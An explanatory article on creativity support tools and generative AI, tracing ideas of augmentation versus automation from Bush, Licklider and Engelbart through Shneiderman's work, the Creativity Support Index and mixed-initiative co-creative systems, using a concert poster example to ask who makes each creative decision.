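# Creativity support tools and generative AI: augmentation, automation and human creative agency

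## What creativity support tools are, and what augmentation and automation mean

Creativity support tools are software that helps people explore ideas, make new things, judge them and share them. Examples include drawing programs, music editors and film-editing suites. Under a broad definition, they also include mathematics packages and wikis. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2007), in *Creativity Support Tools*, listed MatLab and Wikipedia as examples. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music, video or designs from an instruction, has complicated the idea of a support tool because it can produce the finished poster or song. Researchers, artists and lawyers disagree about how much of the creating the person then does, partly because they use the words creativity, augmentation, automation and agency in different senses.

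### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists use this definition so often that it is called "the standard definition". "New" here means new to the maker, so Newton and Leibniz both count as creative for working out calculus, regardless of who did it first.

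Philosophers have questioned the value condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, and so fails even as torture, but they still call it creative. Researchers who accept the definition have struggled to turn it into a score, as Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, where they call the two conditions originality and effectiveness.

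The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who interviewed 91 famously creative people, defined creativity as depending partly on other people. In his scheme, a domain is a set of symbols, rules and procedures that a community shares, as in mathematics or biology. The field is the gatekeepers who decide what enters the domain. An individual has a new idea or sees a new pattern, which counts as creative once the field selects it. Shneiderman uses this scheme and admits that readers may find it disturbing, since it lets journal editors, patent examiners and symphony directors decide what is creative. For a concert poster, the domain would be the conventions of graphic design, and the field would be art directors, clients and prize juries.

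Neither definition specifies how much of the work the person must do. A jury could find a poster fresh and useful without knowing whether a designer drew it or generated it from a one-sentence prompt.

### Productivity tools and creativity tools

According to Shneiderman, computing professionals spent half a century building productivity tools for jobs like processing insurance claims, booking airline seats and entering orders. Those jobs had clear requirements, and managers could judge the software by time per task, cost per transaction and errors per order. Creativity tools are harder to specify and evaluate because the requirements for a discovery or a good song are vague and users behave in unorthodox ways. Success also has no obvious measure, since a songwriter who discards nine choruses out of ten may be working well.

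This makes the tools hard to test. *Creativity Support Tools* (Shneiderman, Fischer and colleagues, 2006) reports on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation sponsored for 25 researchers and graduate students. The participants recommended long case studies of people at work and were skeptical of laboratory experiments that give people a toy problem for a few hours. Their objection applies to any short experiment with generative AI, which can show what people make in an afternoon but very little about how a designer's habits change over a year.

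There is also no sharp boundary between the two kinds of tool. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people and AI creating together, excluded basic spell checkers and simple data retrieval as routine automation. A generative AI tool is harder to classify, because a marketing department can rate it by how many posters it produces per hour while a designer at the same company cares whether any of them are good.

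### Where the idea of augmentation comes from

The hope that machines would strengthen thought is older than personal computers. In *As We May Think*, Vannevar Bush (1945), who had directed the United States' wartime scientific research, separated creative thought from repetitive thought and proposed handing only the repetitive kind to machines. Adding a column of figures was repetitive, he argued, and so was combining facts by established logical steps once someone had chosen the data and the process. Making those choices was the creative part. He also imagined the memex, a device that would hold a person's books, records and communications and let its owner consult them quickly. Bush called it an "enlarged intimate supplement" to the owner's memory.

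In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, and acknowledged that he was the only subject. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then took only a few seconds to see what they meant. He was also embarrassed to find that clerical feasibility had largely determined which problems he tried.

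Licklider proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this from mechanical extension, where a machine extends a person's arm or eye, and from automation, where the people who remain mostly do what engineers could not mechanise. He did not expect this division of work to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions.

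In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it for their own needs and find solutions. He named four means of augmentation: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He therefore proposed to improve the combination of a trained person, their equipment and their ways of working, of which the computer was only one part.

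Engelbart gave the example of an architect working at a screen with a computer called his "clerk". The architect has already thought of several layouts, and the clerk never proposes a building itself. It draws the steep hillside in perspective, shows the excavation as he specifies it, and calculates that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Bush, Licklider and Engelbart all described systems in which people set the goals and judge the results, while the machine does the work in between. A text-to-image generator also does the work in between, but that work now includes choices that Engelbart's architect made himself, such as where to put the walls.

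### One product can do both

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself a job that a person used to do. Creative work consists of choices as much as jobs, so the definition should also include decisions. Automation here means using a machine to carry out a task, or make a decision, that a person would otherwise have carried out or made. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do more or better work while that person still makes the decisions that shape it.

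Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, define augmentation more loosely, as people collaborating closely with machines on a task. That definition is too loose here, because someone can collaborate closely with a machine that makes all the choices that matter. Their main creative example is still very useful. Symrise, a fragrance company, used an AI system to search its database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between customer groups and ingredient combinations. For two years, the company's master perfumers confirmed, rejected and refined what the system found. Symrise then judged the model good enough to generate new formulas without the perfumers.

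The perfumers now enter the customer's objectives and constraints, and often adjust them after seeing the output. They choose one of the proposed formulas by smell, experience and intuition, which the machine cannot do, and then use the system again to try different dosages, sometimes through hundreds of rounds. So a single product automates generating ideas and augments setting goals and choosing among results. The order of events also matters, because the perfumers' judgements over two years helped build the model that then took over one of their tasks.

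Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the level of automation and the level of human control are separate dimensions, and that designers should aim for a high level of both. He objects to putting augmentation and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential ten-level scale of that kind in 1978. A typesetting program that spaces every pair of letters automatically, and lets the designer override any of them, offers high levels of both automation and control. It is much less clear whether a program that composes the whole page can do so.

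### The parts of the work, and agency

The 2006 workshop report lists nine steps that engineering teachers use. They begin with defining the problem, continue with generating ideas, evaluating and deciding, and end with communication and implementation. A shorter division into five parts is more useful here. Framing is deciding what problem to work on, what the work is for and what would count as success. Generating is producing candidates. Judgement is evaluating them and deciding what to keep, change or discard. Executing is turning the chosen idea into a finished work, and claiming is putting one's name to it and taking responsibility for it.

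Creative agency is a person's actual power to decide, for their own reasons, what a work will be. Some philosophers, including Berys Gaut, think nothing is creative without agency. On this view, a snowflake isn't an example of creativity, even if it is new and beautiful, because nobody made it. Nor is a lovely pattern that a snowboarder's tracks form when seen from the air, if the snowboarder never intended it. Gaut describes creativity as working through choice, evaluation, understanding and judgement. Margaret Boden, however, has been willing to call natural processes creative.

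The words "for reasons of their own" address a problem that Cao (2026) describes in *What Makes Creation Human?*. A system may correctly predict from a designer's past preferences that she will like blue, without understanding why she has reason to use it in this particular work. Cao also warns against treating output as agency, since a person can finish far more works than before without having any more say in their direction. *I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit* (2026) places agency partly in the ability to question, redirect, transform or reject what the AI produces.

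The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control of what one makes. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, draw on earlier psychology to argue that this feeling does not reliably reflect how much a person contributed. Psychological ownership, the feeling that a work is one's own, can differ from both.

### A concert poster, made four ways

Suppose a designer has to make a poster for a jazz trio's concert. With a drawing program, she starts from a blank page, draws the picture and sets the type. A variation tool takes her first draft and offers a dozen alternatives in layout, typeface and colour. If the tool can suggest alternatives unprompted, it is a mixed-initiative system, in which both the person and the software can start an action or propose a change. With a text-to-image generator, she types one line asking for a moody blue jazz trio poster,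 adds the date and place, and gets four finished images.

An agentic tool plans and carries out several steps by itself from one instruction. For example, when a user tells it to get a poster out for Friday's concert at a club, it reads the club's listing, writes a brief, makes drafts, ranks them and posts the top-ranked one on the club's page.

| Decision | Drawing program | Variation tool | Text-to-image generator | Agentic tool |
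|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Audience | Designer | Designer | Nobody; defaults fill the gap | Software, from the listing |
| Mood | Designer | Designer | Designer | Software |
| Central image | Designer | Designer | Software | Software |
| Layout | Designer | Designer, from software's options | Software | Software |
| Typeface | Designer | Designer, from software's options | Software | Software |
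| Colours | Designer | Designer, from software's options | Designer names blue; software does the rest | Software |
| Wording | Designer | Designer | Designer | Software |
| Which version to keep | Designer | Designer | Designer, from four | Software |
| When to release it | Designer | Designer | Designer | Software |

The entries depend on how she uses each program. If she gave the generator a long instruction and a sketch, she would decide the image, the layout and most of the colour herself. If she told the agentic tool to stop for approval, she would make the decisions in the last two rows. Conversely, a designer who keeps the drawing program's default typeface has let the manufacturer choose it. Some rows also matter more than others. The choice of audience affects the mood, the picture and the type, so whoever chooses the audience partly decides those too.

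The row on which version to keep needs careful reading because, with the generator, she chooses the version but from a range she did little to set. Cao makes the general point that someone can write many prompts and make the final selection while working mainly within the possibilities the system provided.

Software can also show users such choices before it generates anything. Wang and Pushkarna, at Google DeepMind, built a system that turns an instruction into a diagram, with solid borders around the things the user named and dashed borders around those the model inferred. It then asks questions, each with three to five suggested answers and a "You Decide" button, so the user can delegate individual decisions to the model.

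Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the system for half an hour and rated its effect on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change. The average was 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, defined as willingness to claim public credit. One participant, who had chosen among options at every step, felt no ownership of the final product and was unsure it was what they had originally wanted. The researchers did not measure how many of the decisions participants made themselves. With eight colleagues and no comparison group, the study cannot establish how the system affects people in general, but it does show that people can feel in control of a process and still hesitate to call the result theirs.

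Two designers could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about who made the poster. Shneiderman and those who follow him regard all four programs as tools and the user as the creator. Others see the more active systems as creative partners that contribute something the person would not have thought of. Some compare directing a generator to photography, and so count it as creating, while others compare it to commissioning a picture from somebody else. Critics who focus on the workplace care less about how the designer uses the program than about her employer, who may have decided that she will use it and on what terms. Some researchers worry about homogenisation, the growing similarity of works by different people, which could occur across thousands of posters even if every designer was pleased with her own.

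## Shneiderman's view: tools support creation and the user creates

Shneiderman holds that people create and software helps them. He founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland and developed most of his ideas about creativity between 1997 and 2007, long before software could generate images from short text prompts. In 2007 he compared creativity support tools to telescopes, microscopes and cameras, writing that these devices make discoveries possible but are "still only tools", and that the users carry out the act of creation. He had put it more bluntly in *User Interfaces for Creativity Support Tools* (1999), where he wrote that computers have "no more intelligence or creativity than a wooden pencil" and that he rebelled at the suggestion that machines are or could ever be creative. He repeated the pencil comparison in a talk covered in Health Imaging's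 *SCAR opening session*, where he joked that U.I., meaning "you and I", mattered more than A.I.

### The case for crediting the user

Shneiderman points out that technology has always been part of creative work, from Leonardo's paint and canvas to Pasteur's microscopes and beakers. He hoped software would open up new kinds of expression to its users, as the potter's wheel and the mandolin had done. People who use those tools get all the credit for what they make.

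Shneiderman also argued that a work's purpose comes from the person making it. In *Supporting Creativity with Powerful Composition Tools for Artifacts and Performances*, Shneiderman (2000) argued that an artist facing a blank sheet of paper brings a lifetime of learning to it, and that naive observers who see only paint or pixels miss the intentions behind them. Writers likewise have to settle their goals, audience and rhetorical style. He wrote that those tasks "cannot be automated", though software can support them with examples, templates and step-by-step procedures.

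This is the most persuasive part of Shneiderman's case, because it explains why so much automation doesn't change who the author is. If a designer decides that her poster should make a jazz trio look dangerous, because the club's regulars think of jazz as background music, that decision is still hers when software spaces the letters automatically.

It is also the most dated part. The agentic tool in the poster example reads the club's listing and writes a brief that specifies the audience. Shneiderman could answer that the club wrote the listing, so the software has only copied a human purpose. That answer works if the listing names an audience. But if the software fills in the usual audience for jazz posters, nobody has really chosen that audience, and the user has agreed to it only by not objecting.

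Shneiderman cared about responsibility at least as much as credit. In his published debates with Maes, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he complained that the popular press kept describing the computer as the active and responsible party, when programmers or operators cause computer failures. If a club's poster goes out with the wrong date, the club will want to talk to a person, and calling the software a creator lets that person blame the software.

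Shneiderman tends to conflate the claim that machines cannot be creative with the claim that people should be able to understand software, control it and answer for the results. The second claim does not depend on the first, since someone could think an image generator creative and still want the designer to be in charge of it. The pencil comparison is relevant only to the first claim, and it has become weak because a pencil, unlike an image generator, cannot turn a sentence into four finished posters.

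### Three schools of creativity, and their software

Shneiderman sorted the literature on creativity into three overlapping schools and drew software requirements from each.

Structuralists think people can be creative by following an orderly method, often with stages such as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. One such method, TRIZ (the Theory of Inventive Problem Solving), has 40 potential phases. Structuralists want systematic tools with progress indicators and reminders of what is still missing. Dramatica Pro, a program for screenwriters that Shneiderman described in 2000, is a tool of this kind. It came with 67 templates from familiar films, and writers started a new screenplay by answering 50 questions, or 250 in the advanced version.

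Inspirationalists want to break old habits of thought. They recommend visiting scenic places, working on unrelated problems, meditating and looking at random photos or inkblots. Software that supports this approach includes image libraries, thesauri, sketching programs and concept maps. IdeaFisher, for example, was essentially a dictionary of associations, in which "food" led to apples, cafes and washing dishes. Shneiderman noted that users apparently enjoyed it but its benefits were "still being understood".

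Situationalists, among them Csikszentmihalyi, treat creative work as social. They study a creator's family, teachers, peers and rivals, and ask, for example, whether the Nobel Prize promotes creative work. For software, this means email, collaboration tools and shared scientific notebooks that guide a group through months or years of work.

An image generator can supply endless images to prompt ideas, much as random photos do in Shneiderman's account of inspirationalist software. But a generated image can also go straight onto a poster, whereas an inkblot gives someone an idea without becoming part of the finished picture. Shneiderman's inspirationalist software only had to provoke people, so he didn't have to settle who made the result.

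### Genex: collect, relate, create, donate

Shneiderman wanted a framework that programmers could build from. He called it genex, for "generator of excellence", echoing Bush's memex. *Codex, Memex, Genex* (1998) presents genex systems as possible successors to the printed book and the Web. By 2000 the framework had four phases and eight activities, and drew on Csikszentmihalyi's idea that a creator needs access to a domain and contact with a field.

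| Phase | Activities | What the poster designer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Searching digital libraries; visualising data and processes | Look through fifty years of jazz posters |
| Relate | Consulting peers and mentors | Show a rough sketch to a colleague |
| Create | Free association; "what if" exploration; composing; reviewing and replaying past sessions | Draft, compare layouts, go back to Tuesday's version |
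| Donate | Disseminating results | Publish the poster and archive it for others to learn from |

The phases do not have to come in this order. A designer might search the archive again after a colleague dislikes the sketch, and any activity can occur in any phase. Shneiderman thought many of the tools already existed and that the main challenge was connecting them. For instance, a user should be able to paste search results into a chart, then email the chart to a colleague who could keep working on it.

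Composing is only one of Shneiderman's eight activities, so a program could compose an entire picture and still leave the designer with much creative work, including research, consultation and the decision to publish. This helps Shneiderman's case, since he never equated creating with making the picture.

Shneiderman's own writing contains a good objection to this view. He quotes the makers of a dance composition tool, who found that refining low-level details may show a choreographer that the high-level theme needs to change. He also says that sketching the same thing repeatedly is productive, partly because it makes artists spend time on the task, which gives them new insights. If people often discover what they want while doing the detailed work, then a machine that does this work for them may also weaken their framing, even though it never changes the goals directly.

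The 2000 paper divides revisions into levels. For an image, the low level covers features such as colour, texture and lighting, the middle level covers layers, cropping and perspective, and the high level covers purpose, style, message and impact. Shneiderman observed that software was good at low-level changes, helped somewhat with middle-level ones and was weak on high-level goals. Text-to-image generators have nearly reversed this. The user types something close to a high-level goal, such as "moody", and the program fills in the lighting, texture and perspective.

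### The design principles of 2007

Shneiderman's stated aim was to let more people be more creative more often. He took seriously the complaint that structured interfaces inevitably limit exploration, and responded with four design principles in his 2007 article.

*Support exploratory search.* Ordinary search engines find facts well, but creative people often don't know what they are looking for. Shneiderman's example is a musician who wants romantic-style sonatas with an accelerating tempo, written in France in the twentieth century. He recommended menus that let users search by several independent aspects at once, such as place and date, and sliders that change the display immediately, so that users can see gaps and outliers. Researchers using one such visualisation program discovered that a protein called RBP1 is involved in controlling cell division.

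Tools should enable collaboration. Early on, people with new ideas fear "rejection, ridicule, and rip-off", so they need a safe place to admit uncertainty and a record of who said what. Later they need test situations, preview audiences and media partners.

*Provide rich history-keeping.* Edison tested more than 4,000 filament variations for his light bulb. Software can record every alternative a user has tried, so the user can compare them, return to an old one and change it, or send an interesting one to a colleague. Users can also replay a saved sequence of steps on new material.

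Creativity support tools should have low thresholds, high ceilings and wide walls. This means they should be easy for novices to start using, be powerful enough for experts' ambitious work, and offer both groups a wide range of functions. Designers can do this by building the program in layers and letting users move up as their skill grows.

A text-to-image generator has a very low threshold. Its ceiling depends on what the user can do after the first image. The ceiling is low if a designer can only change the prompt and try again, however impressive the images are, and much higher if she can redraw one part, such as a pianist's hands, keep the rest and compare the result with earlier versions.

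### His own cautions

In 1999, Shneiderman warned that creativity software might increase social inequality by raising the costs for people who wish to take part. He also warned that many people may not want to be more creative, and that dictators and criminals could use the tools too.

A year later he added dangers that sound more familiar now. Tools may limit users to a narrow range of possibilities and, at worst, to little more than "painting-by-numbers". Viewers of a polished product may overestimate the skill of the person who made it. Experts may feel threatened when work that used to take great skill becomes common, as some artists did when photography arrived.

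PowerPoint's AutoContent Wizard, which Shneiderman discusses at length, shows how a tool might limit its user. A user who chose a financial overview got ready-made slides for topics such as the agenda, highlights, income and revenue by division. Someone who fills in those slides writes every number but perhaps decides very little about what the audience needs to hear. Shneiderman was relaxed about this. He wrote that critics may complain that a book-review template or a rhyming dictionary devalues the process, but that the outcome is "still very much the author's product". In 1999 he even thought music software could realistically recast a user's motif in the style of Brahms or Beethoven.

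Some people sum up Shneiderman's view by calling such tools "springboards". The label came later, but it fits his description of composing fairly well. Users start from examples, templates and procedures they have collected, then revise their work and evaluate it. The metaphor assumes that they move beyond their starting material. A generated layout fits this description if the designer reworks it until it suits the trio, but not if they just add the date and send it to the printer.

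### The debate with Pattie Maes

In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes at two conferences. Maes directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, which built programs that act for a user without waiting for each instruction. They debated computer interfaces in general, but their arguments apply closely to agentic creative tools.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982. In such an interface, users point at what they want to change, see the result within a tenth of a second, and work in small, reversible steps. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, arranged by age and days spent waiting for a treatment decision. His team took some odd yellow lines in the display for a bug, but clicking on them revealed a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people spot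 so quickly.

Maes thought people had too much to keep track of and would eventually have to delegate. Computers now gave them access to a huge, changing and unstructured network, and most new users had no training. Her agents learned a user's habits, acted without being asked and kept running while the user did something else. One of them, Kasbah, could sell a second-hand CD on its owner's behalf. The owner might tell it to ask for $12, go no lower than $9, bargain hard and finish within two months, and the agent would negotiate with the buyers.

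She also argued that better interfaces would never remove the need for this. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she wouldn't fix it. She accepted that delegating meant giving up control over the details, and that she would never learn about cars, because there were other things she wanted to learn.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes said agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and said adaptive software could be useful "below the table", so long as the part users see stays predictable. For example, when someone saves a file, the computer makes complicated choices about where to put it on the disk, but the user only needs to know that it will be there later.

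Maes limited her argument to errors that do little harm, such as an agent suggesting the wrong web page. Bad creative drafts seem to fit this description, since a designer can reject a bad poster in a second. The greater risk is that she accepts a passable one because it is already there. Maes's car analogy is also weaker for creative work, because a designer may find out what she wants only by doing the work, whereas a driver already knows that he wants a working engine.

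During one debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all his pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman held himself responsible for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback, but not the camera.

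### When control and automation pull apart

Shneiderman's earlier view anticipates his 2020 framework, which treats human control and automation as separate dimensions. A piano gives its player a great deal of control with almost no automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives its user almost no control. The question is whether creative software can offer high levels of both.

Automation can sometimes clearly leave the user in control of the choices that matter to her. Engineers at Stork Townsend designed a custom gearbox with Autodesk Inventor, which automatically generated matched pairs of gears and the constraints on how the parts fit together. They could then edit the gears through the same interface. Autofocus works similarly for a photographer who understands it. She decides what should be sharp and the camera adjusts the lens, so she doesn't lose any choice she cared about.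 She can also check the result by looking at whether a face is in focus.

In these cases, automation can increase without reducing human control because a person has already specified the result and the machine only has to achieve it. An image generator also chooses details that the person hasn't specified. If a designer asks for a moody jazz trio, the program picks the faces, the instruments, the room and the direction of the light. She could control those choices by specifying each one, but then she would be automating less. For decisions like these, more automation can mean less control, as the older single scale predicted.

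Judging from his earlier work, Shneiderman would probably reply that this describes a bad interface. The designer should be able to preview several alternatives, see what each change would do, set constraints and reverse any step. She might keep the pianist's face the same and vary the room, drag a slider from gloomy to bright while watching the picture change, or return to the ninth version and branch off from there. She can be in control without making every choice by hand, provided she can see and change the choices that matter.

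This is a good reply and probably covers most of the revising, but it works less well for the number of choices in a picture. Maes warned that tool designers cannot just keep adding sliders and buttons, and a designer using the tool is unlikely to question a choice she hasn't noticed. Previews also don't solve the problem Cao raised, that the user chooses within a range the system set. If all twelve rooms are smoky basements, she can pick freely among them without considering that the trio plays in a converted swimming pool.

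Predictability is the other difficulty. In the 1997 debate Shneiderman wanted users to have a clear idea of what their actions would produce, yet the same prompt can produce four different posters. He could hide the variation if the designer didn't care about it, as with the location of a file on a disk, but here she is choosing between the variations. By 2007 he was listing surprise as part of the "creative landscape", and a sidebar by Linda Candy in the same article describes a software instrument that responds to a trombonist by generating sounds and images. Musicians said it was like playing with a partner. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these positions is to let the content surprise people while keeping controls such as "undo" dependable.

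### The Creativity Support Index

*Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) presents a questionnaire for measuring how well a tool supports creativity. People can complete it in five minutes after using the tool. Cherry and Latulipe based it partly on Shneiderman's design principles and took its structure from a NASA workload survey.

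The index has six factors: collaboration, enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion and whether the results were worth the effort. Users rate their agreement with two statements per factor, each from 0 to 10, which gives every factor a score out of 20. They then compare the factors in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that matters more for the task. The number of times a user picks a factor, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. To get the final score, researchers multiply each factor score by its weight, add the results and divide by 3. The weights always sum to 15, so the highest possible total is 20 × 15 = 300, and dividing by 3 puts the index on a scale of 0 to 100.

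Here is an invented example for somebody using a drawing program alone.

| Factor | Score out of 20 | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Expressiveness | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Results worth effort | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Immersion | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Enjoyment | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Collaboration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 222 |

The index is 222 ÷ 3 = 74. Without the weights, the same ratings would total 66 out of 120, or 55 per cent. The weighted score is higher because this user doesn't care about the things the program does badly.

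Cherry and Latulipe compare the scores to school grades, with an A above 90 and an F below 50. In one of their studies, 16 people rated Google Docs 87.73 on average after each spent half an hour writing a story in it with a partner. Five photography students gave Photoshop 84.20, and 11 people sketching in a simple drawing program gave it 64.79. Each score applies to a particular combination of tool, task and users, so these numbers do not rank the programs. When people repeated a sketching session three weeks later, their overall scores from the two sessions had a decent correlation of about 0.64, but the correlation for collaboration was only 0.24. The task involved no collaboration, so participants hadn't known how to answer the statements about it. The final version lets them mark those statements as not applicable, which counts as zero.

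### Could a tool that does everything score well?

None of the 12 statements is about who made the decisions. The collaboration statements are about working with other people, so they don't measure what the software contributed. The expressiveness statements come closest, but they record only whether users felt able to be creative and expressive.

Suppose a club manager in a hurry and an illustrator both use the one-line poster generator and give it identical ratings.

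| Factor | Score out of 20 | Manager's weight | Illustrator's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results worth effort | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Exploration | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Enjoyment | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Expressiveness | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Immersion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Collaboration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager's index is 80, higher than the drawing program's 74, although the generator chose nearly everything in the picture. The illustrator's is about 55. So a loss of expression can lower the index noticeably if the user cares about expression, but hardly lowers it otherwise. That is reasonable for judging whether a product suits its customers, but the manager's 80 is not evidence that he did much creating.

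The factor for results and effort especially favors automation, because almost any decent result is worth it if a tool brings the effort close to zero. During early testing, one participant objected to a statement that treated tedious, repetitive interaction as a flaw, because that was how they drew, and Cherry and Latulipe reworded it. They also left out a group of words, led by "motivation" and "imagination", that had emerged when 300 people rated what matters to the creative process, because they wanted to measure the tool and not the person. That was sensible for an index of tools, but it means that readers can learn little from a high score about what the person brought to the work.

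Researchers across the field have had similar priorities. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) surveyed 173 empirical studies of creativity support tools from ten years of computing literature. About 90 per cent measured user experience and 54 per cent measured the quality of what people made, but only 15 per cent measured benefits to the users themselves.

Researchers have tried to adapt the measurement to AI. In *Melete*, Murturi, Yee-King and colleagues examine the Creativity Support Index as a measure for mixed-initiative systems, where the quality of the interaction between user and software matters in its own right. Wang and Pushkarna go further by using separate ratings for agency, ownership and authorship, but these are still reports of how people felt.

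Measuring users' actual agency would require recording which decisions they made, which suggestions they changed and which they accepted untouched. The history-keeping that Shneiderman recommended in 2007 could record much of this, but not the users' reasons. A designer who keeps the first layout because it is exactly right leaves the same log as one who keeps it because she has run out of time. Shneiderman favoured visiting experts for an hour or two a week over one to four months while they worked on their own problems. These visits might help by giving researchers time to ask about those reasons.

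## The system as a creative partner

Some researchers think software can contribute ideas of its own and increase its user's creative agency. They base this view on human collaboration. Suppose a colleague looks at the designer's draft and points out that the trio plays in a converted swimming pool, so a smoky basement makes no sense. The designer still chooses the picture, but she now has an option she hadn't considered and a reason to take it.

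Software that proposes alternatives or flags problems could give people more to decide, just as the colleague's remark showed the designer that the setting was a choice. Software can therefore influence a decision without taking it away from the person, but only if she notices the proposal and can refuse it. If a program redraws the basement as a pool without telling her, it has made the decision for her, even if the pool looks good.

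### From nanny to colleague

In 2005 the psychologist Todd Lubart described four roles for computers in creative work, which Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) summarise. A nanny manages the user's time and takes over routine jobs such as saving files. A pen-pal passes information between the artist and an audience or co-authors. A coach advises on techniques for generating ideas, and a colleague is creative itself or contributes new ideas in dialogue with people. For the poster, the nanny would keep every draft and the pen-pal would send one to the club. The coach might suggest that the designer list ten places where nobody expects to hear jazz, and the colleague would draw the swimming pool.

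The first three of Lubart's roles fit easily with Shneiderman's preference for tools. Kantosalo and Toivonen, who work in computational creativity, a field that builds software meant to be creative in its own right, complain that Lubart's scheme still treats the computer as a tool. That seems a little unfair, given the fourth role. Kantosalo and Jordanous also worry that people's assumptions about what computers can do limit the roles people give them.

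Users seem to want a partner for only part of the creative process. According to Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026), in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, people use large language models almost exclusively to explore ideas and rarely to evaluate or select them. Users may avoid relying on the models for evaluation because the models are poor judges, or because they assume so. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Khurana and colleagues, in which users strongly preferred semi-autonomous systems with explicit controls, especially for exploratory creative tasks.

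### A map editor that makes suggestions

Much of the early work on software partners comes from game design. In *Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos (2014) asked whether a machine merely creates things with a person or can also foster that person's own creativity.

*Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction* borrows three meanings of "initiative" from research on dialogue: who decides the topic, when each side speaks, and when the problem is solved. The user of a one-line image generator decides all three, while the user of the agentic tool that posts the finished poster decides only the topic. A mixed-initiative tool can contribute unprompted while the user still sets the topic and decides when the work is finished.

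Sentient Sketchbook, a tool that Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius presented in a 2013 paper of the same name, lets a game designer sketch a rough map by placing tiles on a grid. For a strategy game, she might place two players' bases, some mountains between them and a few gold mines. The tool checks whether the map is playable, shows the routes players could take and evaluates properties such as balance. If she has walled in one of the bases, she finds out immediately.

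Meanwhile the tool evolves alternatives from the user's own drawing, according to *SuSketch* (2021), a paper on a later tool of the same kind. It makes altered copies of her map, keeps the most promising ones, alters those and repeats. It keeps playable and unplayable maps in separate groups, favouring the playable maps that differ most from the rest and the unplayable maps that are closest to becoming playable. The alternatives appear in real time, without her asking. She can replace her own map with one of them, or ignore them all and keep drawing.

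This arrangement makes it easy for the designer to refuse the system's suggestions, because she already has a map and keeps it if she does nothing. With a generator that works from a one-line prompt, she has no version of her own to fall back on, so she ends up with the program's output unless she changes it.

In *Can Computers Foster Human Users' Creativity?*, Liapis, Yannakakis and colleagues treat the computer's contribution as an outside stimulus that prompts lateral thinking, much like the inkblots that Shneiderman's inspirationalists use.

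It is harder to decide how far the suggestions should suit a designer's taste. In *Designer Modeling for Sentient Sketchbook*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius propose adapting them to her style, current focus and goals, and they model style from the choices she makes. But in his thesis, *Searching for Sentient Design Tools for Game Development*, Liapis argued that a tool could accommodate a designer's intentions or "even subvert them". A tool that predicts her taste better is less likely to show her something she would never have tried. The tool's developers have to decide how far its suggestions should depart from her taste, and she may never know what they chose.

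### Assistance without usurpation

Gallotta and colleagues bring this approach to language models. They want "semi-autonomous" partners that generate alternatives based on the user's specifications. The user evaluates the alternatives, chooses among them, asks for refinements and has the final say, and the system records who contributed what.

Gallotta and colleagues would like designers using LLMaker, their level editor, to be able to right-click an enemy in the game and start a conversation about it. They suggest that a writer could similarly highlight a passage and ask for criticism. FlexMind, a system by other researchers, lets people ask for the trade-offs of each generated idea and for ways around them, and these workarounds then become requests for revision. If a request is ambiguous, Gallotta and colleagues think the system should ask a question before it generates anything. For the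 poster, it might ask whether the club wants to attract its regulars or new customers.

A model could watch the user work and interrupt only when it has something relevant to add, but it is unclear which signals should trigger an interruption or when help becomes distraction. Interruption is less of a problem in Sentient Sketchbook, because a designer can take in a small map at a glance. A comment on a paragraph takes time to read, so it interrupts the writer even if she rejects it.

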